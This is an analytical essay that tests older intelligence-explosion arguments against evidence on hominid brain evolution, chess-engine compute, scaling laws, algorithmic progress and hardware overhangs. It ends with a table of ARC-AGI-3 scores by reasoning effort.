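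Whether brains grew steadily is disputed. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) describes the same fourfold enlargement, from around 350 ml in the earliest hominids to an average of 1,499 ml in *Homo sapiens* of the late Palaeolithic, but finds frequent periods of stasis. It argues that social and other processes within species would have produced a smoother curve. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, links large brains in primates to living in large groups for protection against predators. He finds that species could afford much larger brains only if they ate more fruit, and he argues that hominids followed a similar trajectory. The timing of brain growth may therefore have depended more on predators and food than on how hard brains were to improve.

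Yudkowsky has another argument that doesn't rely on measuring skulls. He says that if every gain in intelligence were harder to achieve than the last, competitors should have nearly caught up with the leader. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over the world with a vastly better poison, yet only one species has language and technology. Until fairly recently, though, there were near competitors. As *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) recounts, Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and died out only around 40,000 years ago. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, no larger than an *Australopithecus* brain. These close relatives shared most of our head start, so they don't prove that returns diminished. But they make the gap between us and chimpanzees look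 less like the natural result of a process in which the leader always gets further ahead.

### Why brains grew instead of shrinking

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19%. If more thinking would bring little advantage, or more neurons would add little thinking, natural selection should favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. Hominid brains grew instead. Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox: an efficiency gain can make a resource so useful that people use more of it overall. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms raised the return on larger brains, and that greater intelligence continued to give a net reproductive advantage.

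Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference between humans and *Australopithecus* was probably in the algorithms. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so evolution would have needed far less time if a larger brain had been enough. The fourfold increase in brain size therefore doesn't show what the same increase would do without better algorithms, but it does refute the claim that any large gain in intelligence takes a hundred times the hardware.

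The inference assumes that brains grew because selection favoured larger ones. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominid species without any direct selection for brain size. In the model, brains grow because brain size is genetically correlated with late-developing ovarian follicles, and this correlation arises when individuals face a challenging environment and seemingly cumulative culture. The model may have the wrong cause even though it reproduces the sizes. But if González-Forero is right, larger brains are not evidence that the benefits of extra thinking outweighed its drawbacks.

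Human brains also seem to have shrunk somewhat since their late Palaeolithic peak, which by the same Jevons reasoning suggests that returns levelled off. Yudkowsky already suspected this because Neanderthals had large brains. He pointed out that the limit might lie in how many children intelligence leads people to have (John von Neumann, for example, had one).

Both texts also cite the correlation between brain size and IQ among living people. Muehlhauser and Salamon put it at about 0.35 and use it to give a rough feel for what larger machine brains might do. Yudkowsky puts it at about 0.3. Later estimates are mostly lower:

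- Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found 0.24. The first such meta-analysis, in 2005, had found 0.33 from 1,530 people. Depending on which studies they included and how they analysed them, Pietschnig and colleagues could get anything from 0.10 to 0.37, but three quarters of the reasonable choices gave 0.26 or less.
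- *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019) used a single large sample to avoid mixing incompatible studies. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) gives the result as 0.276 for 18,426 people.
- *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* (2024) cites a lower figure of 0.19, from 13,608 adults.

If the correlation between brain size and IQ is 0.24, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 IQ points above average, compared with just over five points if it is 0.35. Yudkowsky worried that childhood nutrition or parasites might explain the correlation. Studies that use inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment suggest that some of it is causal. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* (2025) reports evidence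 that larger brains raise cognitive ability, though its estimates vary considerably from one genetic variant to another. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* (2023) finds effects in both directions.

Yudkowsky used the figure mainly to show that ten more IQ points don't require a brain twice the size, so the lower value matters little to his argument. It weakens the chapter's "rough feel" more. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence, so differences in brain size among people are a poor guide to what a much larger mind could do.

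### Gains that happen only once

The difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees may be much smaller than the Moon landings suggest, because there are far more humans and they can pass on what they learn. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, our ancestors gained enormously from crossing it, but a machine more intelligent than we are couldn't get that same gain again.

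In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in detail that people survive on cultural knowledge that nobody could have worked out alone. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who starved to death in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived successfully. They had eaten nardoo, a local fern, without knowing how to prepare it safely. Henrich also describes tests in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others. On this account, much of the benefit of a larger brain came from being able to absorb a growing body of culture.

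Yudkowsky considered this objection in 2013, in a long imagined exchange. He argued that individual intelligence must matter too, because a chimpanzee with perfect communication still wouldn't learn linear algebra. He added that we may have barely crossed the threshold. Humans pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs might copy a whole skill, or make thousands of copies of an Einstein who can share thoughts. He also gave the best reply to this, which is that going from no accumulation to 1% might be worth more than going from 1% to 99%. Against that reply, he asked why the printing press, which only improved on speech and writing, seems to have brought even larger gains than they did. The question is fair, but there were also far more people and knowledge by the time the press arrived.

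Yudkowsky takes a similar view of a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can think about anything thinkable. Any computer can in principle simulate any other, and so could an immortal person with endless paper, but someone who can't understand linear algebra would still not understand it after simulating von Neumann by hand. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed large thresholds, but doubts that such a young species is 99% of the way past them and is extremely sceptical that none lie ahead. This is a reasonable argument for expecting further gains of some kind. But the evolutionary argument was supposed to show that gains of the same size keep coming, and culture makes it impossible to infer that from human history.

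Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew a different lesson in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Chimpanzees did not depend on science, technology or accumulated culture, so natural selection had hardly favoured the abilities these require. When it began to favour them in our ancestors, easy improvements were available and progress was fast. AI developers try to make useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements along the way, without a comparable jump near the human level.

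This is a good argument against a sudden jump. It also weakens the case for lasting returns, because a long-neglected ability may improve quickly when the first steps are easy. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on whether developers optimize for the ability that matters. A language model trained to predict text may become good at AI research as a by-product, much as the human ability to do algebra was a by-product of evolution. Once developers train models directly on programming and research, fewer neglected improvements of that kind should remain.

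### Lucky planets and human engineers

Intelligence may be extremely hard to evolve without our noticing, because planets where it failed to evolve have no observers. Yudkowsky answers this objection with an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that builds on earlier work by Hanson. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and one lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred, almost all of them will fail. The few who succeed will have spent, on average, about as long on the ten-hour lock as on the hundred-hour lock, because anyone who took the usual time on either ran out of time.

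If evolution had several such hard steps, they should therefore be spread fairly evenly through the history of the lucky planets where all of them happened. The origin of life and the first multicellular organisms are plausible candidates. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to us are too short to be likely to include a hard step. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of the fifty million years or so since our mouse-like ancestors, so the route from them to humans was probably about as hard as it looks.

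He admits to little confidence in any policy advice based on this, and the theory of observer selection is itself controversial. Even if the theory is right, it addresses only the role of luck. It doesn't establish how much selection occurred over the last few million years, and it can't show what comes after humans, because the fossil record stops with us. On that question, Yudkowsky relies on there being no known reason why minds should become much harder to improve just above our level.

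The argument from evolution also has to apply to engineering. Natural selection has rarely produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, but an engineer can plan the whole wheel. So Yudkowsky expects engineers to find each stage easier than evolution did. He finds evolution's head start of hundreds of millions of years less daunting because a gene with a 3% advantage needs 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since most of the brain's machinery would already be in place.

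AI has not acquired abilities in the order that evolution did. Programs wrote fluent essays before any robot could look after itself as well as a rat. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in a footnote, saying that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything like one, using methods that didn't extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do. If machines acquire abilities in such a different order, the spacing of evolution's milestones is a poor guide to how difficult the engineering milestones are.

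### Do enlarged neural networks count as evidence?

Scaling up neural networks looks like a repeat of hominid evolution. Human brains look, in their gross anatomy, like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. Similarly, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 from the year before, but more than a hundred times as many adjustable parameters. GPT-2 wrote passable prose, and GPT-3 could also pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, without being programmed separately for each one.

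This supports a possibility that Yudkowsky raised but could not quantify. He thought an AI might become capable of sustained self-improvement just by running the same design on vastly more hardware, as adding more identical bricks can make a nuclear pile go critical. He also noted that evolution could hardly have found human algorithms in spider-sized brains, because each improvement would have brought too little benefit to spread. But he generally expected software to matter more than size, and the success of enlarged networks is evidence against that view.

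The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 doesn't show that returns are undiminished. Hominid brains grew fourfold in several million years, while that single step took a hundredfold increase in the network's size. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's error and its size, data and computation, imply that each further reduction in error by the same proportion takes several times more computation. That is closer to the exponential growth in required resources that Yudkowsky thought the fossil record had ruled out. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their general ability owes as much to accumulated culture as ours does, and they can make that gain only once. Finally, people enlarged GPT-2, and the resulting improvement is little evidence of what a network would achieve if it had to improve itself.

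## Hardware or algorithms: what has driven progress in AI

Enlarging GPT-2 a hundredfold was mainly an investment in hardware, and Yudkowsky had not expected such investments to matter so much. In 2013 he wrote that "most of the story in AI has always been about software rather than hardware". Computers still had to be good enough, because on a very weak machine an early algorithm performs so badly that refining it gains little. But he called it "entirely pointless" to predict when AI will arrive by extending a graph of Moore's law. Better algorithms get more out of the same computer, so there is no fixed amount of computing power at which AI becomes possible.

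Yudkowsky uses Hans Moravec as a cautionary example. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain from what people then knew about the visual cortex, and argued that Moore's law could continue until supercomputers matched it. By Yudkowsky's account, that meant a hundred trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had predicted, but no human-level AI appeared.

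Yudkowsky hedged his main view, and his hedges describe the language models of the 2020s better than that view does. He wrote that an intelligence explosion might begin when "somebody with money" applies an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that "don't entirely fail to scale". He also couldn't rule out that a large organization would run its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start. Such an AI might think slowly and be hard to speed up, but the worse its algorithms were, the more it could gain by improving them.

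### More minds, larger minds or better ones

His preference for software comes from his argument with Hanson about what a society would do with a great deal of computing power. It could run more minds, larger minds, faster minds or better-designed minds. Hanson's model had only more minds. Yudkowsky thought this was the least valuable option, and ranked them like this:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

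Yudkowsky ranks speed above quantity because many projects consist of steps that must follow one another, so a hundred people working for one year can't replace ten people working for ten. Several slow processors running in parallel also can't always imitate a fast one, though a fast one can imitate them. He ranks size above quantity because ten small processors with a narrow connection between them can do no better than one processor with the same total power, and on many problems they do much worse. From this he guesses that a brain four times as large would help a researcher more than three extra colleagues would, though he admits to "considerable handwaving". He ranks quality highest because no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual output, and he attributes most of that difference to algorithms.

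Yudkowsky also cites a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played against the World, a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by majority vote, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum during the game, and he acknowledges that this substantially weakens the evidence. Most of the voters also weren't strong players, which weakens it further.

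Neural networks support the lower half of the ranking. A hundred copies of GPT-2 use about as much computing power as one GPT-3, and nobody would choose them for a difficult task. The upper half is harder to test because quality and size are partly interchangeable in machine learning. An algorithm that does the same work with half the computation is worth as much as a second computer. But this also means that quality and size can be measured in the same units and their contributions compared. Chess has the longest record, and both texts rely on it.

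### What Deep Blue ran on

Muehlhauser and Salamon compare two programs that played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue beat him in 1997 using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, and Deep Junior drew a match with him in 2003 using about 15 billion. They conclude that chess algorithms became a hundred times more efficient in six years. (In a version of the comparison that circulated online, a misplaced zero gave Deep Junior 150 billion, which would make the gain only tenfold.)

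Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue with a later chess program, Deep Rybka 3. He puts Deep Blue at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second and an Elo rating of about 2,700, and Rybka at 2.4 billion operations per second and a rating of 3,202. By these figures, Rybka was far stronger with about a fifth of the computing power.

The two texts' figures for Deep Blue differ by a factor of more than a hundred, because the 2013 report's figure of 11.8 billion leaves out nearly all of the machine. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips that Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed only to play chess. The ordinary processors examined less than 1% of the positions. According to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, a general-purpose computer would need 100 billion instructions per second to match one of the chips, so the 2013 figure is too small to include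 even one. It is close to the usual rating of the host computer without the chess chips, and it counts floating-point arithmetic, which chess programs of that period hardly used.

Hsu puts the whole machine's sustained speed at 200 million positions per second. At up to 40,000 instructions per position, this comes to about 8 trillion instructions per second, with a theoretical ceiling of 40 trillion. The chapter's figure of 1.5 trillion comes from Moravec's estimate of 1 to 3 trillion and implies about 7,500 instructions per position. Both figures count the same thing, but they differ in how much ordinary computing they treat as equivalent to one chess position.

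The Rybka figure is also wrong. Its computer had an Intel Q6600 processor, whose four cores each run at 2.4 billion cycles per second and can perform several operations per cycle. The true maximum is around 38 billion operations per second.

| Machine | Operations per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, in the 2013 report | 11.8 billion | floating-point arithmetic on the host computer |
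| Deep Blue, in the 2012 chapter | 1.5 trillion | equivalent ordinary instructions |
| Deep Blue, from Hsu | 8 trillion | equivalent ordinary instructions, sustained |
| Deep Junior | 15 billion | instructions, at peak |
| Rybka, in the 2013 report | 2.4 billion | clock ticks of one core |
| Rybka, corrected | 38 billion | operations on four cores, at peak |

Correcting both mistakes helps Yudkowsky. Rybka had between a fortieth and a two-hundredth of Deep Blue's computing power, where he had claimed a fifth. (He elsewhere has Deep Blue examining two billion moves per second, which is ten times its sustained speed.)

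The corrected ratio still exaggerates what programmers achieved. Hsu explains that a method too slow for software may work well in a chip, where many circuits can check different features of a position at once. This let Deep Blue evaluate each position in great detail. Nobody writing for an ordinary processor would use 40,000 instructions on a position, so part of the "efficiency gain" comes from dropping work that made sense only in custom chips. The measures of strength are also rough. Rybka's rating came from 1,251 games on a Swedish list of chess computers, whereas Deep Blue's strength is known almost entirely from twelve games against one opponent.

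Deep Blue's history supports both sides. Programmers first tried to imitate the way people think about chess. In the late 1970s, the success of a program called Chess 4.5 suggested that raw speed might be the more fruitful approach, and Hsu began his project partly to see what would happen if he made a leading chess machine a thousand times faster. But speed was not enough to win the first match against Kasparov, in 1996. The score was level after four games, but by then Kasparov had found Deep Blue's weaknesses, and he easily won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu's team put chess knowledge ahead of speed and passed up software work that could have made the machine two to four times faster.

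Some of these algorithms did as much for chess programs as a far faster computer would have. A program that stops its search at a fixed depth may stop in the middle of an exchange of queens and misjudge who is winning. Quiescence search keeps following captures until the position settles. Hsu cites an early test in which a program with this feature matched one without it that looked four moves further ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Looking four moves further can mean examining a thousand times as many positions, whereas quiescence search only doubles or quadruples the number, so adding it was worth as much as a computer several hundred times faster.

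### Beyond two famous matches

A few striking examples don't show the usual rate of progress. Later in 2013, MIRI published a broader survey by Katja Grace, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. She looked at satisfiability problems (a kind of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and other optimization problems, and machine learning. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and her noisy data suggested that hardware was responsible for roughly half of this. Go and the physics simulations gave similar results. Overall, she found that algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much as hardware.

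Grace also warns that people tend to notice a field because its software has improved. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimization that airlines and factories use, roughly doubled in speed every year, but people drew attention to them because of that speedup. In satisfiability competitions, where the organizers chose the problems in advance, solvers improved by only 5–15% a year.

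Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022) attribute still more of the progress to hardware. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, they examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in each field. They also found that steady improvement on the usual measures required exponential growth in computing power. Both studies contradict the claim that progress in AI, or in computing generally, has come mostly from software. An even split between hardware and software better fits the evidence from before the era of language models.

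### What a scaling law costs

Since then, researchers have measured the returns on computing power much more precisely. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its error is a measure of how surprised it is by the piece that actually comes next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula for the error in terms of model size and data. For a developer who divides the available computation between the two in the best way, it reduces to approximately

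L = 1.69 + K / C^0.15

Here L is the error, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and K is a constant. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict perfectly what a writer will say next. Only the second term can shrink. Doubling C reduces it by 10%, and each halving of it takes about a hundred times as much computation. Epoch AI researchers reanalysed the data in 2024 and got a slightly larger exponent, which lowers that factor to about fifty.

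This resembles the fizzle case, in which exponentially growing effort brings only linear gains. If anything, it looks worse. If the part of the error that can shrink is 0.3, cutting it to 0.2 takes about 15 times as much computation. Cutting it to 0.1 takes a hundredfold increase on top of that, and no amount of computation would bring it to zero.

However, the error is on a logarithmic scale, like Elo. If a model's error falls by 0.1, the probability it gives to a passage of 100 tokens rises about 22,000-fold on average. So 15 times the computation produces an improvement that looks small when measured by error and enormous when measured by probability. Neither scale measures what people want from a model, such as the ability to find a bug or design an experiment. In the fizzle story, chip makers also stopped building new factories, whereas AI companies have paid for vastly more chips.

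Scaling laws also show that Yudkowsky was too dismissive of forecasts based on computing power, at least modest ones. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the company accurately predicted the finished model's error from runs that used up to 10,000 times less computation. Such a forecast works because the method stays the same. It can't show when a model will be able to replace a researcher, which is the kind of question Moravec asked, and Yudkowsky's objection still holds for that kind of forecast.

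### Where the efficiency gains came from

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, found that the computation used to train machine learning models doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for the leading models was similar, at four- to fivefold growth a year.

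Algorithms also improved quickly. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which each year's progress makes a model perform as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. But they found that growth in computation had improved performance more than better algorithms had.

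Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress indirectly, as the improvement that remains after accounting for model size and the amount of data. Their estimate therefore includes gains from better-chosen text and more careful training as well as from new designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023, a figure they took from the work of Ho and colleagues. They removed the best-known innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each had helped. Together, these innovations explained less than a 10-fold gain. Innovations they hadn't tested, but for which other researchers had published estimates, added less than another factor of 10. At small scale, they could therefore account for less than a 100-fold gain out of the estimated 22,000.

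Most of the rest came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which most language models used before 2017, read a text one piece at a time and carry a summary forward. The transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, can process all the pieces of a passage together. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several scales and found that the transformer's error falls faster as computation increases, so its advantage is modest in small models and huge in large ones. By extending these trends to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

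If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the "halving every eight months" came from a single discovery whose value rose because companies built larger models, rather than from a steady stream of discoveries that each reduced the compute needed for all models. The exact share is uncertain because their result depends on extrapolating well beyond the models they trained. But the small-scale experiments are hard to reconcile with a 22,000-fold gain that applies at every size.

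Other ways of measuring haven't narrowed the range much. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and a different group of colleagues put many tests of ability on a common scale and estimated how much less computation newer models needed to reach the same level. They found a faster rate of improvement than the 2024 study did, but the results were broadly consistent and the uncertainty remained wide. Test scores reflect improvements that prediction error misses, such as training a model to follow instructions, but they also rise when developers prepare their models for the tests.

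### An old computer with new software

One of Yudkowsky's claims can be tested against these figures. He wrote that in any area of computing that is visibly improving, you are usually better off with modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than with ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one.

In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) found that the computation a dollar buys on graphics processors, the chips that train most neural networks, doubles about every two and a half years. Chips with special circuits for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks tolerate add roughly another factor of ten. The table extends each rate over a decade, except for small models, where it gives the eleven-year total.

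| What improved | Roughly how many times |
|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, ordinary arithmetic | 16 |
| Computation per dollar, with special circuits | 160 |
| Algorithms, for small models | less than 100 |
| Algorithms, at the 2024 study's rate | 33,000 |
| Total computation for the largest models | 1,000,000 |

He was right by a wide margin for a large model, where new software on the old computer wins, but the result is close for a small one. The largest number in the table, in the bottom row, comes mostly from companies buying far more chips and running them for longer, with better chips accounting for only a small part. Both the people who graphed Moore's law and the people who mocked them were thinking about what a computer of a given price could do. Hardly anyone asked how much spending might grow, except in an aside like the one about "somebody with money".

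### Why nobody can divide the credit

Hardware and algorithms do not contribute separately to AI progress, though any claim that algorithms were responsible for 40% or 60% of it assumes that they do. Yudkowsky had already recognized this. He gives the example of a million-dollar innovation that makes a company 1% more efficient, which is a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars and a great one for a company worth a billion. In the same way, a better algorithm is more valuable with more hardware, and vice versa.

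In chess, the gain from a better algorithm can be calculated. The simplest program examines every possible sequence of moves down to some depth. Alpha-beta pruning, which Deep Blue used, abandons a bad move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. If the program looks at the best moves first, this roughly doubles the depth it can reach, so examining N positions achieves about as much as examining N² without pruning. Hsu points out that for Deep Blue, which searched close to 40 billion positions per move, the speed-up could be as large as 40 billion times. If the program looked at the worst moves first, there would be no speed-up.

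Suppose a program without pruning examines a thousand positions. A computer a thousand times faster would let it examine a million, and adding pruning on the old computer would have about the same effect. With both, the program would examine a million positions and do about as well as if it had examined a trillion without pruning, which is a billion times as many as it started with. If the faster computer came first, hardware gets credit for a factor of a thousand and the algorithm for a factor of a million. If pruning came first, the shares are reversed. Both accounts are correct, even though the programs and computers are the same in each.

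The transformer has the same property in a milder form. It also suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, because it processes a whole passage at once. A recurrent network has to finish each step before starting the next, which leaves much of such a chip idle. Researchers also needed experiments to find better methods. Hoffmann and colleagues found that DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. A model a quarter of its size, trained on more than four times as much text with the same amount of computation, performed better. The improvement was purely in method, but finding it took more than 400 training runs.

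The past rate of algorithmic progress is therefore an uncertain guide to how fast an AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. People achieved that rate while their computing power was growing about fourfold a year, which let them run more experiments and made the transformer more valuable as models got larger. An AI with a large but fixed stock of chips could still discover something like the transformer and get the whole gain at once. It would then need another discovery to keep improving, because it couldn't use larger models to get more value from the last one.

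## Hardware and software overhangs

How far an AI could get on a fixed stock of chips depends on how many chips there are when it starts. Muehlhauser and Salamon say in a footnote that if cheap hardware arrives before the algorithms for general intelligence, there could be a "computing overhang", with enough inexpensive computing power to run many AIs as soon as somebody writes the program. Most people now call this a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky relies on the same idea when he expects an AI to spread onto existing machines before it builds any.

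### When the software comes last

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast that Moravec, Solomonoff and others had made in various forms. They predicted that computers would outdo the human brain within a few decades and that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades, so AI should arrive before 2060. The second step is the weak one, because people can have fast enough computers without knowing how to write the program. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the pair's conference talk, explains what follows if software is the harder part.

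If hardware is holding AI back, somebody will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. The AI will need nearly all of that computer, so there will be little room for more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving for years after it is good enough, and whoever finds the right program can immediately run many copies of it, or a faster or larger version. An early intelligence explosion should therefore be fairly gradual, growing at first only about as fast as Moore's law, while a late one should be sudden. Sandberg thought it would be hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth.

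Sandberg took the software obstacle seriously. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without any comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suggested that AI might need rare insights that had to come one after another, so that adding researchers would help little. A breakthrough after decades of disappointment would catch most societies unprepared. He also mentioned slowing Moore's law on purpose, but doubted that anyone would want to.

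Others imagined a much larger overhang. *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, as saying that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, and that it would also find "an Internet worth of computers to take over".

People often conflate three claims that could each be true without the others: that idle hardware exists, that one trained model can run as many copies, and that more computation makes a given model more capable.

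### Is there any idle hardware?

There is little usable hardware overhang in 2026. AI companies buy chips about as fast as manufacturers can make them. SK Hynix, which makes the fast memory that AI chips need, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its whole output for 2026. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had chips in storage because it lacked buildings with enough power for them. Those chips weren't a usable overhang, because no program could run on them without power.

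Most of the world's phones and laptops sit idle for much of the day, but a large AI model won't fit on any one of them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes can hold about a sixtieth of that. About sixty laptops could share the model, but they would have to exchange intermediate results over home internet connections for every word it wrote. Tallinn's picture fits a compact, clever program better than it fits the AI that companies have built.

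Still, hardware can be part of an overhang even when it is in use. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term by whether large quantities of hardware can be diverted to powerful AI once the software exists, and chips serving customers can be diverted. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on serving users. Diverting everything used to serve users would have increased its research computing by about two-fifths, which is useful but far short of several orders of magnitude. A company that bought or seized its rivals' chips could gain more.

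Given how companies now make AI, the makers of the first human-level AI would not necessarily lack the hardware to run more copies, even though the situation described so far resembles Sandberg's hardware-limited case, in which they do.

### A hundred thousand copies

Sandberg compared the size of a project's computer with the computing power needed to run an AI. A neural network must also be trained, which takes vastly more computation than running one copy of the finished model. After training, those chips are available for other work, including running copies of the model.

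The calculation is short. Call the number of parameters N and the number of tokens in the training text D. (A token is a word or part of a word.) To process one token, the model needs about 2N arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about three times as much per token, because working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much as making the prediction. So training takes about 6ND operations and writing a new token takes about 2N, which means that the training budget would pay for

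6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

The model's size cancels out. With D = 15 trillion, about what Meta used for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, the budget would produce 45 trillion tokens. If training took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the same chips could then write 5.2 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 104,000 copies running at 50 tokens a second each, far faster than anyone types.

The number is so large because training processes a huge amount of text in a short time. A single copy would take 9,500 years to read the training text at 50 tokens a second. The company finishes in 100 days by using thousands of chips at once, and it still has those chips afterwards.

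Several things would lower the figure. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, because they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Processing many conversations together lets them share each fetch, but every copy also needs memory for the text it is working on. Copies also use computation to read, and long documents take extra. If the company had spread the same training over a year, it would have needed fewer chips, and those would run only about 28,500 copies.

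Other omissions make the figure too low. Companies own more chips than they use for a single training run. They also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The formula 6ND leaves out that computation.

The calculation also doesn't measure what each copy can do. If a model can't do research, running a hundred thousand copies of it won't create a research department. Copies that could do research would need to run experiments, and a company that used all its chips to run the copies would have none left for the experiments.

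With those limits, the arithmetic supports the claim in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The arithmetic doesn't show how much so many identical minds could achieve together. But even a project that used every chip it had until training finished can have room for many copies, a possibility Sandberg's argument did not allow for.

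His conclusion could still hold if the first human-level AI takes a lot of compute to run. If it has to generate a thousand times as many tokens as assumed in the calculation, the number of copies falls from 104,000 to about a hundred.

### Paying for longer thought

Yudkowsky worried that an incautious group might run a promising AI on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. In 2013, this would have done little for most neural networks, because a trained network has a fixed size and more chips make it faster but not larger. Extra computing power became more useful in 2024, when companies began to train language models to reason at length before answering. It now gives a model more steps to try ideas and catch mistakes.

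Improving a model's answers by running it longer on each problem can take far more computation. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a set of abstract visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation, which roughly halved its failures. A company with enough chips to run 104,000 copies of a model could run only about 600 if each copy used 172 times as much computation.

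More recent results are harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of OpenAI's model from September 2026 at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task and controls what it can remember between moves. The standard harness carries over only the notes Astra chose to write down. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

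| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Cost | Provider Adapter: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

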